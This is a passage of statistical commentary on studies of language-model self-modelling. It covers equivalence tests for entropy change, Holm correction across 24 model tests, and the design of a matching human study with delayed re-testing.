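Having too little data makes it easier for a model to pass Ackerman's entropy test, when it should make it harder. An equivalence test corrects this. The researcher decides in advance how large a rise in entropy would matter, and the model passes only if the data rule out a rise of that size.

We might set the limit at 0.05 nats, about half of Grok 3's rise on GPQA. To pass, a model would need the upper end of a 90 per cent interval for its change in entropy to be below 0.05. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o easily pass in the interim report, because their entropy clearly fell. But a model whose entropy didn't change would pass only about 21 per cent of the time if the estimate of its change were as uncertain as GPT-4.1's on GPQA, so most such models would need more questions. With GPT-4o's smaller uncertainty, it would pass about 72 per cent of the time.

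To show that a model reacts equally to its own and another respondent's error, a researcher needs the whole interval for the difference in change rates to lie within set limits, for example between −5 and +5 percentage points. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the correlation for self-reports was 0.02 higher in the newest models than in smaller ones, but the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so they describe the result as a failure to find an improvement, not as evidence that the models are equally good.

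### Correcting for many models and tests

Ackerman's summary covers 12 models on two question sets, which makes 24 tests of lift. If no model had any real lift and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent threshold would be 71 per cent.

Holm's method, which Ashuach and colleagues used, keeps that chance at 5 per cent. It ranks the results from the smallest $p$-value to the largest. With 24 tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/24, or about 0.002, the next below 0.05/23, and so on. The procedure stops at the first result that misses its limit. For example, four $p$-values of 0.003, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.04 have limits of 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two results count as significant. The third fails, so the fourth doesn't count either, although it is below its own limit of 0.05.

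Ackerman found that 19 of the 24 lifts were significant, far more than chance would explain, but a correction for multiple comparisons might remove some of the borderline ones. The correction should account for the number of models and question sets. It doesn't need to account for the number of tests each model takes if a model must pass all of them to count as a success, because each extra requirement makes a false success less likely.

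### What would people do?

Ackerman calls for a comparable study in humans, to provide a standard for self-modelling. The claim that a person would change at least 75 per cent of their answers currently rests on an argument about what someone who could mentally rerun the test ought to do. People may do much worse. They might also keep the answers they are sure of when told those answers were wrong, as the models tend to. If so, this tendency wouldn't show that the models simulate themselves differently from humans.

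Memory makes this test harder to run on people. As Kumaran and colleagues note, a researcher can record a model's answer and confidence without leaving it any memory of them, which is impossible with a person. We would give people several hundred questions and wait some weeks for their memories to fade. When they returned, we would show some of them the neutral message and the others the message about a wrong answer. After each new answer, they would say whether they remembered their old one, so that we could analyse the questions with remembered answers separately.

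People can't answer the same question 100 times without remembering it, so a researcher would have to estimate their baseline probabilities from their ratings of each option at the first sitting. The researcher could then fit the same simulated respondents to people and to models. People would probably retain some memory of their answers after the delay without noticing it, so their score would be an upper estimate of how well they can work out an answer they have forgotten.
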